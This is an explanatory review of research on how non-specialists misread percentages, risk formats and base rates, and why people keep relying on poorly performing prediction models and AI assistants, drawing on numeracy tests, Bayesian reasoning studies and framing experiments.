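# How laypeople misread numerical probabilities and why they keep relying on models that perform poorly

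## What are numeracy, model accuracy and reliance?

Psychologists, many of them working on health, study how people without statistical training read percentages, odds and risks. Computer scientists study how people use the output of a model, a program that takes in information about a case and returns a prediction or recommendation. In some of their experiments, many participants follow a model that is wrong at least half the time.

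In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) had people who do small paid tasks online judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw a program's predictions along with a note that the program was right about 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss when there are only two possible answers. They followed the program more often than people who saw its predictions without an accuracy figure.

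Misreading a model's accuracy is different from relying on a poor model, though Lai and Tan connect their result to research on numeracy. People misread the figure if they see 50% and take it to mean something like "fairly reliable". But they could understand the figure perfectly and still follow a model despite evidence that it is poor. Someone who knows that 50% is coin-flip accuracy, and has no idea whether a review is fake, loses nothing by following the model and saves some effort. A person who is hopeless with percentages might still ignore the model because they dislike taking advice from computers. Lai and Tan asked participants about age and education but did not test their numeracy, so their experiment cannot show whether participants followed the model because they misread its accuracy.

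### Numeracy and probability formats

*Numeracy, gist, literal thinking and the value of nothing in decision making* (Reyna and Brainerd, 2023) defines numeracy as "the ability to understand and use numbers". The definition is concerned more with practical use than with schoolroom mathematics. For example, a numerate patient who hears that three medicines carry a 1%, a 10% and a 5% risk of side effects can rank them by risk, and can work out that 5% of 200 patients is 10.

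Researchers usually measure numeracy with a short test. An early one had three questions, and later versions have 11 or 15. The score is called objective numeracy because each answer is right or wrong. Subjective numeracy is a self-rating, in which people rate from 1 to 6, for example, how good they are at working with fractions. The two correlate only moderately, and Reyna and Brainerd argue that the self-rating is not a form of numeracy, because it measures what people believe about their ability. So a report that "more numerate" participants did better may refer to people who solved problems correctly or to people who said they were good with numbers.

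A probability format is a way of writing a probability. The same probability can be written as 5%, 1 in 20 or 0.05, an example from *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency*. Readers do not always treat these formats as equivalent. People with low numeracy are more easily swayed by whether a risk appears as a percentage or as a frequency, according to the review *How numeracy influences risk comprehension and medical decision making* (2009).

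A format can also leave out something the reader needs. In *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for people who write decision aids for patients, Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013) object to the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it omits which people the figure covers and over what period. "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" includes both. A note that a program is "50% accurate" similarly omits which reviews the figure covers.

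Matters get harder when a reader has to combine two facts, such as how common a disease is and how often a test for it goes wrong. Natural frequencies are a format for this situation: counts of cases, all from one stated group. Take the primer's example of 10,000 people, of whom 30 have colorectal cancer. Fifteen of those 30 test positive. So do 300 of the 9,970 who are healthy. That makes 315 positive tests, and 15 of the 315, or 4.8%, belong to people with cancer. The 30 in 10,000 is the base rate, which is how common the outcome is before anyone takes a test. In percentages the same problem has a base rate of 0.3%, a 50% chance of a positive test for people with the cancer and a 3% chance for people without it, and the reader has to calculate

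(0.003 × 0.5) ÷ (0.003 × 0.5 + 0.997 × 0.03) ≈ 0.048.

Trevena and colleagues print the base rate in their percentage version as ".003%", which is a hundred times too low and would make the answer about 0.05%. Fourteen specialists in risk communication missed the error, so laypeople are not alone in having trouble with the percentage version.

### Accuracy and reliance

A model's accuracy is the share of its predictions that are correct. Lai and Tan tested their program on 320 reviews not used in its training, and it classified 87% of them correctly, or about 278. They told some workers this true figure and gave others a lower, false one, such as the 50% in the opening case.

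Stated accuracy is what users are told about a model's accuracy, and observed accuracy is what they can count for themselves once they learn the right answers. Suppose a worker reads that a program is 50% accurate, then sees the right answers to ten reviews and finds that the program got nine of them. The stated accuracy is 50% and the observed accuracy is 90%, but the true accuracy could differ from both and be, for example, 87%.

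An accuracy figure also means little unless it is compared with alternatives such as random guessing. Half of the reviews in Lai and Tan's study were fake, so guessing would be 50% accurate on average. On a question with four options, guessing would be only 25% accurate, and a model with 50% accuracy would be twice as accurate as guessing. Base rates matter too. If 95% of reviews were genuine, a program that always answered "genuine" would be 95% accurate but would never catch a fake.

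Reliance is acting on a model's recommendation. Researchers distinguish it from trust, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. People can rely on a system they do not much trust because they have nothing better, or say they trust a system and then not follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at .425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so the questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation in reliance. The field uses these terms loosely. For example, Lai and Tan use "trust" for the percentage of predictions that people followed, which is a measure of reliance.

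Two measures of reliance turn up again and again in the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed:

- agreement fraction = decisions that match the model's ÷ all decisions
- switch fraction = decisions that the person switched to match the model's ÷ decisions on which the person at first disagreed with it

The agreement fraction and the switch fraction can differ widely for the same person. Suppose a worker judges 20 reviews, at first disagrees with the program on eight of them, and then switches to its answer on three of those eight. Her final answers match the program's on 15 of the 20 reviews, so her agreement fraction is 75%. Her switch fraction is three out of eight, or 37.5%. Of the 15 matching answers, she had given 12 before seeing the program's predictions.

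Neither fraction shows whether following the model was a good idea. Over-reliance means following a model more than the evidence available to the user justifies.

### Four kinds of evidence that a model is poor

What evidence does the user have, then? It can come in four forms, and they make different demands.

A stated overall accuracy, like the 50% in the hotel case, is a single number for all of the model's predictions. The user gets it before seeing how any case turns out and has to know how to use it. If trouble with numbers explains why people follow poor models, the effect should be clearest when users are given this number.

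Low confidence on a single case is also usually expressed as a number, but that number varies from case to case. A program with 87% accuracy overall might assign a probability of 95% to its verdict on one review and 55% to the next. The 55% gives the user reason to check that review more closely, but it doesn't make the model a poor one. This assumes that the confidence figures are sound, so that the program is right on about 55% of the cases to which it assigns 55%. A model can also assign high probabilities to wrong verdicts, and then the figures mislead even a user who reads them correctly.

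Errors that the user sees corrected require no percentages. In one experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students discussed five questions with an AI assistant, one after another, and learned the right answer after each. For some students the assistant argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. They had only to notice and remember. The weakness of this kind of evidence is that it builds up slowly. Other students had an assistant that was right in two of the four, and an adviser with a true accuracy of 80% would do that badly or worse about 18% of the time by luck alone. (Four misses out of four is another matter: for the same adviser the chance is about 1 in 600.)

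Some warnings are general, such as the notice on many chatbots' screens that the system can make mistakes. It doesn't give an error rate or identify which answers may be wrong. The notice would be true of both a model that errs once in a thousand answers and one that errs every other time, so even a user who takes it seriously can't tell how much to discount the advice.

Studies differ in which of these their participants received, and readers of the headlines can easily miss it. Lai and Tan varied the stated accuracy. Jones and colleagues varied the track record, and in their second experiment they left out the corrections and changed nothing else. Those students could still hold the assistant's arguments against what they already knew, which is worth something when the questions are easy for them, but nobody ever showed them that the assistant was wrong. Lai and Tan likewise had a group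 that saw the program's predictions with no accuracy figure. (Even these workers learned the right answers to three practice reviews before they began, so "no evidence" is a slight exaggeration in their case.)

When people follow a model's bad advice with nothing to warn them, the advice has misled them. Researchers need cases where people had some evidence against the model and still followed its advice before they can ask whether those people misread the evidence or understood it and set it aside.

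### How the experiments work

Most of the experiments use one of two designs. In a group comparison, some participants do the task with the model's advice and others do it without, and the researchers compare the groups. Lai and Tan put 80 workers in each group and gave each worker 20 reviews. One group saw only the reviews, and each of the others also got one kind of help. In a variant of this design, researchers give everyone the advice but tell each group something different about its accuracy.

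However, nobody knows what a given person in the advice group would have answered alone. People who guess on a two-way question will match the model about half the time. Suppose a group without advice matches the model's answers on 50% of reviews and a group with advice matches them on 70%. The advice then seems to have changed people's answers on 20 of the 50 percentage points of reviews where they would otherwise have disagreed with the model, or 40%. This estimate applies to the group as a whole and assumes that the advice didn't push anyone away from the model's answer.

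In a before-and-after design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, each participant answers alone, then sees the advice, then answers again. Researchers can therefore see every change of mind, which they need to calculate the switch fraction. Jones and colleagues had students answer 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rate their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The students then discussed five of the questions with the assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered each one again after discussing it. Twenty of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review used the before-and-after design, and four showed participants the advice from the start (some papers did both).

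A before-and-after experiment could understate how much people rely on a model in ordinary use, because a person who has already committed to an answer may defend it, or may have thought harder than somebody who sees a recommendation from the start. It can also miss some effects if it forces a choice between two answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments that compared people with and without access to AI advice and let them decline to answer. Far fewer people declined when they had the advice, although it was usually wrong.

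The participants in all these studies are laypeople, meaning they have no special training in statistics or in the task itself. Lai and Tan recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and paid them a dollar for the 20 reviews plus two cents for each correct answer. Jones and colleagues recruited 140 psychology undergraduates and kept 123 after attention checks. Numeracy research leans more on patients, who typically lack both medical and statistical training, as Reyna and Brainerd point out. One dataset in *A new adaptive testing algorithm for shortening health literacy assessments*, for instance, comes from 165 adults who were recruited online or at a New York hospital's clinics and took an eight-question numeracy test.

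A patient choosing a treatment has more reason to study a percentage than an online worker with two cents at stake on a hotel review, so findings about one may not apply to the other. Raees and Papangelis raise a similar concern about the reliance experiments. Of the 22 papers they reviewed, 20 used novices, and about half of the 22 list this as a limitation. Laypeople also don't necessarily have low numeracy. Many undergraduates and online workers would do well on a numeracy test, and an experiment that never gave them one cannot show that those who followed a poor model were the ones who misread the numbers.

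## How do non-specialists misread numerical risk information?

In a typical numeracy test, people convert a percentage into a count, pick the largest of three risks, or calculate a probability. The measured rate of misreading depends a good deal on the test and who takes it.

### How researchers measure numeracy

Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues published an early three-question numeracy test in a 1997 study of how women understood the benefit of mammograms. People taking the test guess how many times a fair coin would come up heads in 1,000 flips, turn a percentage into a count, and turn a count into a percentage. Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer (2001), in *General performance on a numeracy scale among highly educated samples*, lengthened the test to 11 questions, many of them about the chance of getting a disease, and gave it to 463 adults aged 40 or over. Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012),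 in *Measuring Risk Literacy*, point out that about 20% of these well-educated adults failed questions about the size of a risk.

The table below gives shortened versions of five questions of this type and the share of American adults who answered each correctly. *Understanding Health Risk Comprehension* (Rolison, Morsanyi and Peters, 2020) cites the 57% for the doubling question from a nationally representative sample. Trevena and colleagues cite the other four results from a national survey.

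| Question | Answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which is the largest risk: 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000? | 1 in 10 | 75% |
| What is 20 in 100 as a percentage? | 20% | 70% |
| What is 1% of 1,000? | 10 | 60% |
| A's risk is 1 in 100 and B's is double that. What is B's? | 2 in 100 | 57% |
| What is 1 in 1,000 as a percentage? | 0.1% | about 25% |

Other groups find such questions easy. *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?* reports an online survey of 858 parents and health professionals in which 96% picked out the highest proportion and 94% got the coin question right. Only 22% got the hardest of the four questions, about a lottery, wrong. A test can't separate people who are good with probabilities from those who are merely adequate when nearly everybody scores near the top.

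Cokely and colleagues built the Berlin Numeracy Test to deal with this. One of its four questions describes a town of 1,000 people, of whom 500 sing in a choir. A hundred of the singers are men, as are 300 of the 500 people outside the choir. Test-takers have to work out the chance that a man picked at random sings in the choir. The answer is 25%, because 100 of the town's 400 men do, but a hurried reader could easily divide by the 500 singers and answer 20%. Cokely and colleagues tried out the tests on 300 people in Berlin, most of them current or former university students. On average, they answered 41% of the questions correctly on the Berlin test, compared with 82% on the three-question test and 89% on the 11-question test, where nobody got fewer than five right. A computer version of the Berlin test follows a right answer with a harder question and a wrong answer with an easier one,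 so it needs only two or three questions to place a person in one of four groups.

The best-known self-rating scale has eight questions, such as "How good are you at working with percentages?" According to *Measuring Numeracy without a Math Test*, which introduced the scale, people found it less stressful than the 11-question test, and scores on the two correlated at between .63 and .68. Rolison and colleagues found a weaker correlation, .52, among 1,011 people who took a 14-question objective test. That means the two measures share only about 27% of their variation, so researchers who use the self-rating alone will misclassify many people, some of them overconfident and some too modest.

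The best figures on numeracy in the general population are from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which tests adults' everyday skills about once a decade. In its *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, an average of 25% of people aged 16 to 65 scored in the two lowest numeracy bands, Level 1 or below. The average score was 263 on a scale from 0 to 500, with Finland at 294, the United States at 249 and Chile at 214.

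The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, a later analysis of the same survey, gives a larger figure of 31%. This counts everyone who scored at Level 1 or below in either literacy or numeracy, so it isn't an estimate of low numeracy alone. People at these levels typically struggle with calculations involving whole numbers and common measures, while those at Levels 2 and 3 can do these and also reason with proportions. The share with low skills rose between the two rounds of the survey in 11 of the 27 countries that took part in both, including the United States, though population ageing and immigration account for some of the change. The survey doesn't test probability specifically, and the experiments below suggest that many people at Level 3 would still misread a medical risk.

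### Converting between percentages and counts

Three-quarters of American adults could not write 1 in 1,000 as a percentage, but the question may exaggerate how poorly they understand risk. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, a review by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, suggests that people may have trouble with the decimal point and still understand the risk. For example, someone who writes 1% instead of 0.1% may know that one person in a thousand is very few.

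People who can't easily convert between percentages and counts have to take a number in whatever form they meet it. *Numeracy and decision making* (Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2006) reports four studies of how this affects judgment, and *Numeracy and risk perception*, a set of lecture slides by Peters, gives the details of one. Participants read a psychologist's assessment of Mr Jones, a patient about to leave a mental health facility. Some read that of every 100 patients like him, 10% would commit an act of violence in the first months after discharge, and others read that 10 of every 100 would. Less numerate participants rated the risk he posed at 2.5 on average when they read the percentage and 3.9 when they read the count, on a scale shown in the chart as 1 to 5. Highly numerate participants rated it at 3.7 with the percentage and 3.8 with the count.

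Peters hypothesized that highly numerate people have both forms in mind whichever one they read. This would also explain why, across the four studies, they were less susceptible to framing, the effect of describing one fact in two ways. Suppose a surgeon tells one patient that 90% of people survive an operation and tells another that 10% die. Unless the patients automatically subtract from 100, the first has only the reassuring figure in mind and the second only the frightening one.

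The study of Mr Jones was small, however. Its reported statistics imply 46 participants, or about a dozen for each combination of numeracy and format, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight. Its direction has better support, because Bonner and colleagues also conclude that people tend to see a risk as higher when they read it as a count, especially if their numeracy is low. The two forms are mathematically the same, so the less numerate groups erred by rating them differently, even though no particular rating is correct for a 10% risk.

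Some readers also react too little to the size of a number. Peters describes an experiment in which 58 people, 91% of them graduate students, read simulated intelligence forecasts of a terrorist attack. Each forecast combined a written account of the evidence with a probability of 1%, 5% or 10%. The less numerate participants rated the attack as about equally likely whichever probability they read, and their ratings depended more on how they saw the written evidence. According to Reyna and Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory of how people store and use numbers, a person can register "5%" exactly and still get little meaning from it.

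High numeracy can also lead readers astray. In the 2006 studies, highly numerate people drew stronger and more precise feelings from numbers and from comparisons between them, and Peters and colleagues note that this may sometimes lead to worse decisions. A highly numerate reader can give a comparison too much importance just because it is easy to make.

### Counting cases and forgetting the total

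In another of their 2006 studies, Peters and colleagues used a game in which players win by drawing a red bean without looking. Players choose between a large bowl of 100 beans, nine of them red, and a small bowl of ten beans, one of them red. The chance of winning is 9% with the large bowl and 10% with the small one, yet some people choose the large bowl. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, less numerate students were more often swayed by the extra red beans, and differences in general intelligence did not explain the result.

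Psychologists call this error denominator neglect. People focus on the number of winning beans (the numerator) and give too little weight to the total number of beans in the bowl (the denominator). Some people who choose the large bowl may simply enjoy seeing nine chances to win, since the choice lowers their chance of winning by only one percentage point. The error can matter more in medicine. Suppose that 80 of 800 untreated patients die and 5 of 100 treated patients die. The treatment has halved the death rate, from 10% to 5%, but a reader who compares 80 deaths with 5 will think it is far more effective than that.

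*Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes how Garcia-Retamero and Galesic tested national samples from the United States and Germany with treatments presented this way, in unequal groups. National samples are a useful check on the bean game, whose players were students. Trevena and colleagues conclude from several studies that denominator neglect is greater among people with lower numeracy.

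Being good with numbers helps less when a risk is written as "1 in" some number. The numerator is always 1, so readers have to compare denominators, and a larger denominator means a smaller risk (1 in 100 is half of 1 in 50). Bonner and colleagues report that this format also makes a risk seem somewhat higher than the same risk in other formats. The effect is small but consistent, and it does not appear to be more common among less numerate people. They therefore advise writers to avoid the format, and to use the same denominator when giving several risks as counts, such as 1 in 100 and 2 in 100. Smaller denominators such as 100 are also easier to understand and remember than larger ones such as 10,000.

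### Relative and absolute risk

*Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* describes the same benefit of mammography screening in two ways, as a 25% reduction in the risk of dying from breast cancer and as one fewer death from the disease per 1,000 women. The two figures are consistent if four women in 1,000 would die of breast cancer without screening and three in 1,000 die with it. The fall from four to three is a relative reduction of 25%, because it compares the change with the original risk. The absolute reduction is the difference between the two risks, which is one in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points.

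A reader who knows only the relative reduction cannot tell whether it is large or small in practice. Mammography screening that cuts deaths from 4 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 reduces them by 25%, but so does a treatment that cuts deaths from 400 in 1,000 to 300 in 1,000, which saves 100 times as many people. A reader who mistakes the 25% for a share of everyone screened would conclude that mammograms saved 250 of every 1,000 women. Better arithmetic skills wouldn't help this reader if the leaflet never gave the original risk.

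Even when the original risk is given, many people can't combine it with the relative change. In the table above, only 57% of American adults could say what double a risk of 1 in 100 is. Doubling is about the simplest relative change there is, and leaflets and newspapers routinely use harder ones, such as an 18% increase on a risk of 3 in 1,000, which comes to about 3.5 in 1,000.

Small words such as "to" and "by" can also change what a risk figure means. Rolison and colleagues gave their 1,011 participants 12 problems about health risks, of which they solved 8.6 on average. In one problem, a patient's chance of surviving is increased *to* 70%, and in another it is increased *by* 25%. The first phrase gives the new chance directly. The second requires readers to work it out from the old one, and in everyday English it is unclear how. If the old chance was 40%, an increase of 25% normally means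 a new chance of 50%, but a reader who adds 25 percentage points will get 65%.

People also misread survival rates. Screening can raise the share of patients who survive five years after a cancer diagnosis without lengthening their lives, but many people assume that a higher survival rate must mean longer lives. For example, a man who learns at 67 that he has cancer and dies of it at 70 counts as a death within five years. If screening had found the same cancer at 60 and he had still died at 70, he would count as a five-year survivor even though he lived no longer.

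### A chance of what?

People can misread a percentage when the speaker leaves out the reference class, which is the group or set of occasions that the percentage covers. Bonner and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells a patient about to take the antidepressant fluoxetine that she has a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem. The doctor means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients who take the drug develop one, but the patient might conclude that something will go wrong in 30% of her own sexual encounters.

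This failure differs from the earlier ones. The patient could get a perfect score on the Berlin test and still make this mistake, because the sentence doesn't specify what the percentage is a percentage of. She assumes it refers to the occasions that matter to her. The example shows how the misreading works, but not how many patients make it. Numeracy tests can't measure this either, since their questions normally state the group.

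The simple remedy is to name the group that the number describes. "Of every 100 patients who take this drug, 30 to 50 develop a sexual problem" is hard to misread as a statement about one patient's encounters, and a percentage of a named group can work as well. In *Simple tools for understanding risks*, Gigerenzer and Edwards list single-event probabilities among the especially confusing statistics, along with relative risks and conditional probabilities. The most heavily studied error involves conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one thing given another, such as the chance of a positive test in someone who has a disease.

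### Neglecting the base rate

Suppose 1% of the people in a group have a disease. A test is positive for 90% of those who have it (the test's sensitivity) and for 9% of those who don't (its false-positive rate). If someone from the group tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

With the percentages, the calculation follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

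(base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + share without the disease × false-positive rate)

= (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09)

= 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 ≈ 0.092, or about 9%.

With natural frequencies, the reader starts from 1,000 people. Ten have the disease, and nine of those ten test positive. About 89 of the 990 people without the disease also test positive. Of the roughly 98 people who test positive, nine have the disease, which is again about 9%.

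Most people find an answer this low surprising because the test seems good. The mistake is to answer 90%, or slightly less. But 90% is the share of *ill people* who test positive, and the question was about the share of *positive tests* that come from ill people. Healthy people outnumber ill people by 99 to 1, so even a modest false-positive rate produces far more false positives than true ones. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect because it gives too little weight to the 1% base rate. If the base rate were 10% and the test stayed the same, 90 ill people and 81 healthy people out of 1,000 would test positive, and the chance of disease after a positive test would rise to 53%.

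Doctors make the error too. In a 1982 study, Eddy gave American physicians a problem about mammograms with a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%. About 95 out of 100 estimated the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at around 75%, according to an article from the Association for Psychological Science. The right answer is just under 8%. Their estimate is close to the sensitivity, which suggests that they confused the chance of a positive result given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive result, rather than making a calculation mistake.

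People can also misread risk information without realizing it. *Visual aids improve diagnostic inferences and metacognitive judgment calibration* describes a study in which patients estimated what a positive test meant from its sensitivity, its false-positive rate and the prevalence of the disease. Many got it wrong, especially those with low numeracy, and they greatly overestimated how accurate their answers were. Patients who don't realize they have misunderstood have little reason to ask the doctor to explain.

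### Why do natural frequencies help?

Early research on problems like these led Kahneman and Tversky to conclude that man, as a judge of evidence, "is not Bayesian at all", a line quoted in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage challenged this in 1995 by rewording the problems. Their participants solved 48% of problems stated in frequencies and 22% of those stated in probabilities, according to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a review that also lists later studies with similar results. In one of these, which used tables and tree diagrams as well as text, participants got 42% right with natural frequencies.

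Natural frequencies have a large and well-established advantage over percentages, but people using them still got more than half of the problems wrong in both studies. A leaflet that used natural frequencies would therefore leave many readers with the wrong answer, though fewer than a leaflet that used percentages.

Psychologists agree that presenting probabilities as counts helps people, but they have argued for decades over why. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed that the human mind evolved to work with counts, because people met events one at a time and could count them long before anyone invented probability theory. *Different Visualizations Cause Different Strategies When Dealing With Bayesian Situations* describes this view, known as ecological rationality, which also holds that counts gathered from experience make the calculation shorter. Anyone who has seen nine ill people and 89 healthy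 people test positive needs only one addition and one division to find the chance that a person who tests positive is ill.

The rival nested-sets account holds that natural frequencies help because they make it easy to see which groups are part of others, not because counts have any special power. The nine ill people who test positive are among the 98 people who test positive, and all 98 are among the 1,000. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* explains that, on this account, any other format that made these groups equally clear should work about as well.

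The comparison of 48% with 22% can't show which feature of natural frequencies helps, because switching to them changes several things at once. It replaces percentages with counts, shows how the groups fit inside one another, and does part of the arithmetic for the reader. To separate these effects, a researcher could keep the percentages and write: "0.9% of all people have the disease and test positive, and 8.9% of all people don't have it and test positive." The reader then only has to divide 0.9 by the total, 9.8. If people solve this version as often as the version with counts, counts themselves add little. The opposite test keeps the counts but takes them from separate groups: "10 in 1,000 people have the disease, 90 in 100 people who have it test positive, and 9 in 100 people who don't have it test positive." The reader has to multiply again because the numbers no longer come from one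 stated group.

The second test also shows why the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Supporters of ecological rationality claimed a benefit only for natural frequencies, which are counts that already show how the groups fit together. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning* notes that later exchanges between the camps found substantial overlap on this point. The remaining dispute is mostly about the evolutionary story, which matters little to somebody writing a leaflet because both accounts recommend starting with a single group of people and dividing it up.

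### Education and expertise

More educated people tend to be more numerate, though the link is weaker than one might expect. Education correlated at only .25 with scores on the objective numeracy test in Rolison and colleagues' first experiment, where many participants had been to university. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch gave 178 people an 18-question test on interpreting medical data, scored out of 100. The most educated averaged 69 and the least educated 42. The gap between the most and least numerate was somewhat wider, at 71 to 36. The share of people who answered correctly ranged from 20% to 87% across the questions.

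Professional training doesn't remove the errors either, as Eddy's physicians show. In the survey on birth choices, professionals did only slightly better than parents on the lottery question, at 83% against 78%. Reyna and Brainerd describe research showing a similar problem in law, where judges imposed shorter sentences when they set them in months rather than years. Four years is the same as 48 months, but 48 looks like a big number.

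*Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* finds "collective statistical illiteracy" in patients, journalists and physicians, and attributes much of it to misleading presentation. The case for this view is fairly strong. The physicians who failed Eddy's problem had passed years of examinations, and a change of wording roughly doubled the success rate in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiments. But presentation can't be the whole explanation, because a sizeable minority of the public can't say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 is the largest, and those numbers would be hard to present more clearly.

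### What a numeracy score leaves open

A numeracy score is a rough measurement. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people who do well on some of a test's questions also do well on the others. It usually runs from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly look for about .7 or more. In the Berlin sample, it was .54 for the 11-question test and .59 for the written version of the Berlin test. These values were low partly because the participants were university students, and the easier 11-question test left little room for their scores to differ. Rolison and colleagues got .80 from a more mixed group after adding three trick questions to the 11.

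Anxiety about numbers may also lower numeracy scores. Rolison and colleagues had participants rate how anxious they felt about everyday tasks with numbers, and the more anxious people scored lower on the numeracy test, with a correlation of −.44. Poor skills may make people anxious, or anxiety may impair their performance, and the correlation can't show which. The same experiment found a correlation of .70 between numeracy and understanding of health risks. However, both tests consist largely of sums with risks and proportions, so much of that correlation comes from measuring the same maths skills twice.

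The hardest problem is that numeracy overlaps with general mental ability. Schapira (2012) gave a 20-question numeracy test to 1,000 people in and around Milwaukee and Chicago. Scores correlated more strongly with the Wonderlic, a test of general cognitive ability (.82), than with the 11-question numeracy test (.69). If less numerate people do badly at a task, the cause may therefore be lower general ability rather than a particular difficulty with numbers.

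Other researchers have found that numeracy helps predict people's decisions even after accounting for general ability. Cokely and colleagues report that the Berlin test helped predict how well people understood everyday risks even after they controlled for intelligence, working memory and cognitive reflection (the habit of checking a tempting first answer). *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* cites several more studies with similar results. Peters and colleagues also report that intelligence did not explain their findings, but for the study of Mr Jones the slides mention only "a proxy for intelligence", and a crude proxy removes only part of intelligence's influence. Numeracy probably does contribute something of its own, but researchers can detect this only if they measure general ability in the same people, and many studies give only a numeracy test.

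## Why can people know a probability and still not act on it?

A patient might read that a drug has a 5% chance of helping, correctly convert the figure to 1 in 20, and ask for the drug anyway. Poor numeracy can't easily explain this, because the patient has made no mistake with the numbers. Fuzzy-trace theory offers another explanation. According to *A Theory of Medical Decision Making and Health* (Reyna, 2008), the theory's core idea is that people rely on the gist of information, meaning its bottom line, rather than on verbatim details.

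### Two memories of the same number

According to fuzzy-trace theory, someone who reads "10% risk" stores two representations of it. The verbatim representation is the exact figure. The gist representation is what the figure means to the reader, such as "there is some risk" or "the risk is low". The reader forms the two in parallel, rather than working out the gist from the stored figure, and can lose one while keeping the other.

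Reyna and Kiernan tested this in the 1990s with memory for sentences. Participants studied some sentences and later had to recognise them among new ones, some of which were paraphrases. If gist came from the exact wording, people who remembered a sentence should have been more likely to accept its paraphrase too. They were not when tested shortly after studying, but they were a week later, apparently because they had forgotten the wording and were judging both sentences by their meaning.

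Knowledge affects the two kinds of memory differently. *Supporting Health and Medical Decision-Making* (Reyna, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of memory for official safety information about medicines. Older patients were worse than younger adults at remembering what the text had stated, but better at telling true statements from false ones because they knew more about the medicines. The older patients also thought they had read things they had only inferred.

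### From "some risk" to an exact figure

People usually form several gists of the same information, some more precise than others. The simplest are categorical and distinguish only between some and none, or safe and risky. Ordinal gists distinguish between more and less. The exact number is more precise than either.

The theory's central claim about decisions is that people tend to use the simplest gist that distinguishes the options, even when they have the exact numbers in front of them. Suppose a patient is choosing between a medicine with a 5% risk of side effects and one with no risk. She can distinguish them as "some risk" and "no risk". If the second medicine has a 1% risk instead, both carry some risk, so she has to compare them as "more risk" and "less risk". If the safer medicine also works less well, she may need the actual figures to decide whether the more effective one is worth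 an extra four percentage points of risk.

A gist also depends on what the reader knows and cares about. Reyna and colleagues use the example of a treatment that reduces pain by 30%, from 7 to 4.9 on a ten-point scale. The treatment makes the pain bearable for a patient who cannot bear pain above 6, but not for one whose limit is 4. From the 30% figure alone, either patient could learn only that there will be less pain. Once people have a gist, they apply a value to it, such as "avoiding unbearable pain matters a great deal", and choose accordingly.

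### Framing and the missing zero

The theory's best-known experiments use a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody, which also saves 200 on average. Most people choose the certain option. But when the problem describes the same outcomes as deaths (400 die for certain, or there is a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that 600 die), people tend to choose the gamble.

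Fuzzy-trace theory explains the switch by the categorical gist people take from each option. In the first version, the certain option means "some people are saved" and the gamble means "some people are saved or nobody is". Saving nobody is worse than saving some, so people avoid the gamble. In the second version, the certain option means "some people die" and the gamble means "some people die or nobody does". Having nobody die is better than having some die, so people take the gamble.

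If this is right, removing the "nobody" part of the gamble, which researchers call the zero part, should eliminate the framing effect, and showing only that part should make the effect larger. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) had 1,697 American adults each make four such choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how often they chose the gamble.

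| What participants read | Described as gains | Described as losses | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual wording | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
| The gamble without its zero part | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 |
| Only the zero part of the gamble | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 |
| Both options described in full | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |

The second and third rows fit the theory well, but they are hard to explain with mathematical accounts such as prospect theory, in which people multiply the value of each possible outcome by a weight and add the results. A 2/3 chance of saving nobody adds nothing to the sum, so mentioning it shouldn't matter. Prospect theory could account for these rows if people guess at whatever the wording leaves out, but DeKay points out that it doesn't specify what they would guess.

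Guesses about what the options leave unstated might explain the whole pattern without any gists. "200 people will be saved" could mean that *at least* 200 will be, since the sentence doesn't mention the other 400. The certain option then looks better than the gamble. Similarly, "400 people will die" could mean at least 400, which makes the certain option look worse. Chick, Reyna and Corbin reported in 2016 that framing effects survived after they trained participants to fill in the missing parts. DeKay concludes that one option being more ambiguous than the other may be enough to cause a framing effect but doesn't seem to be necessary for one.

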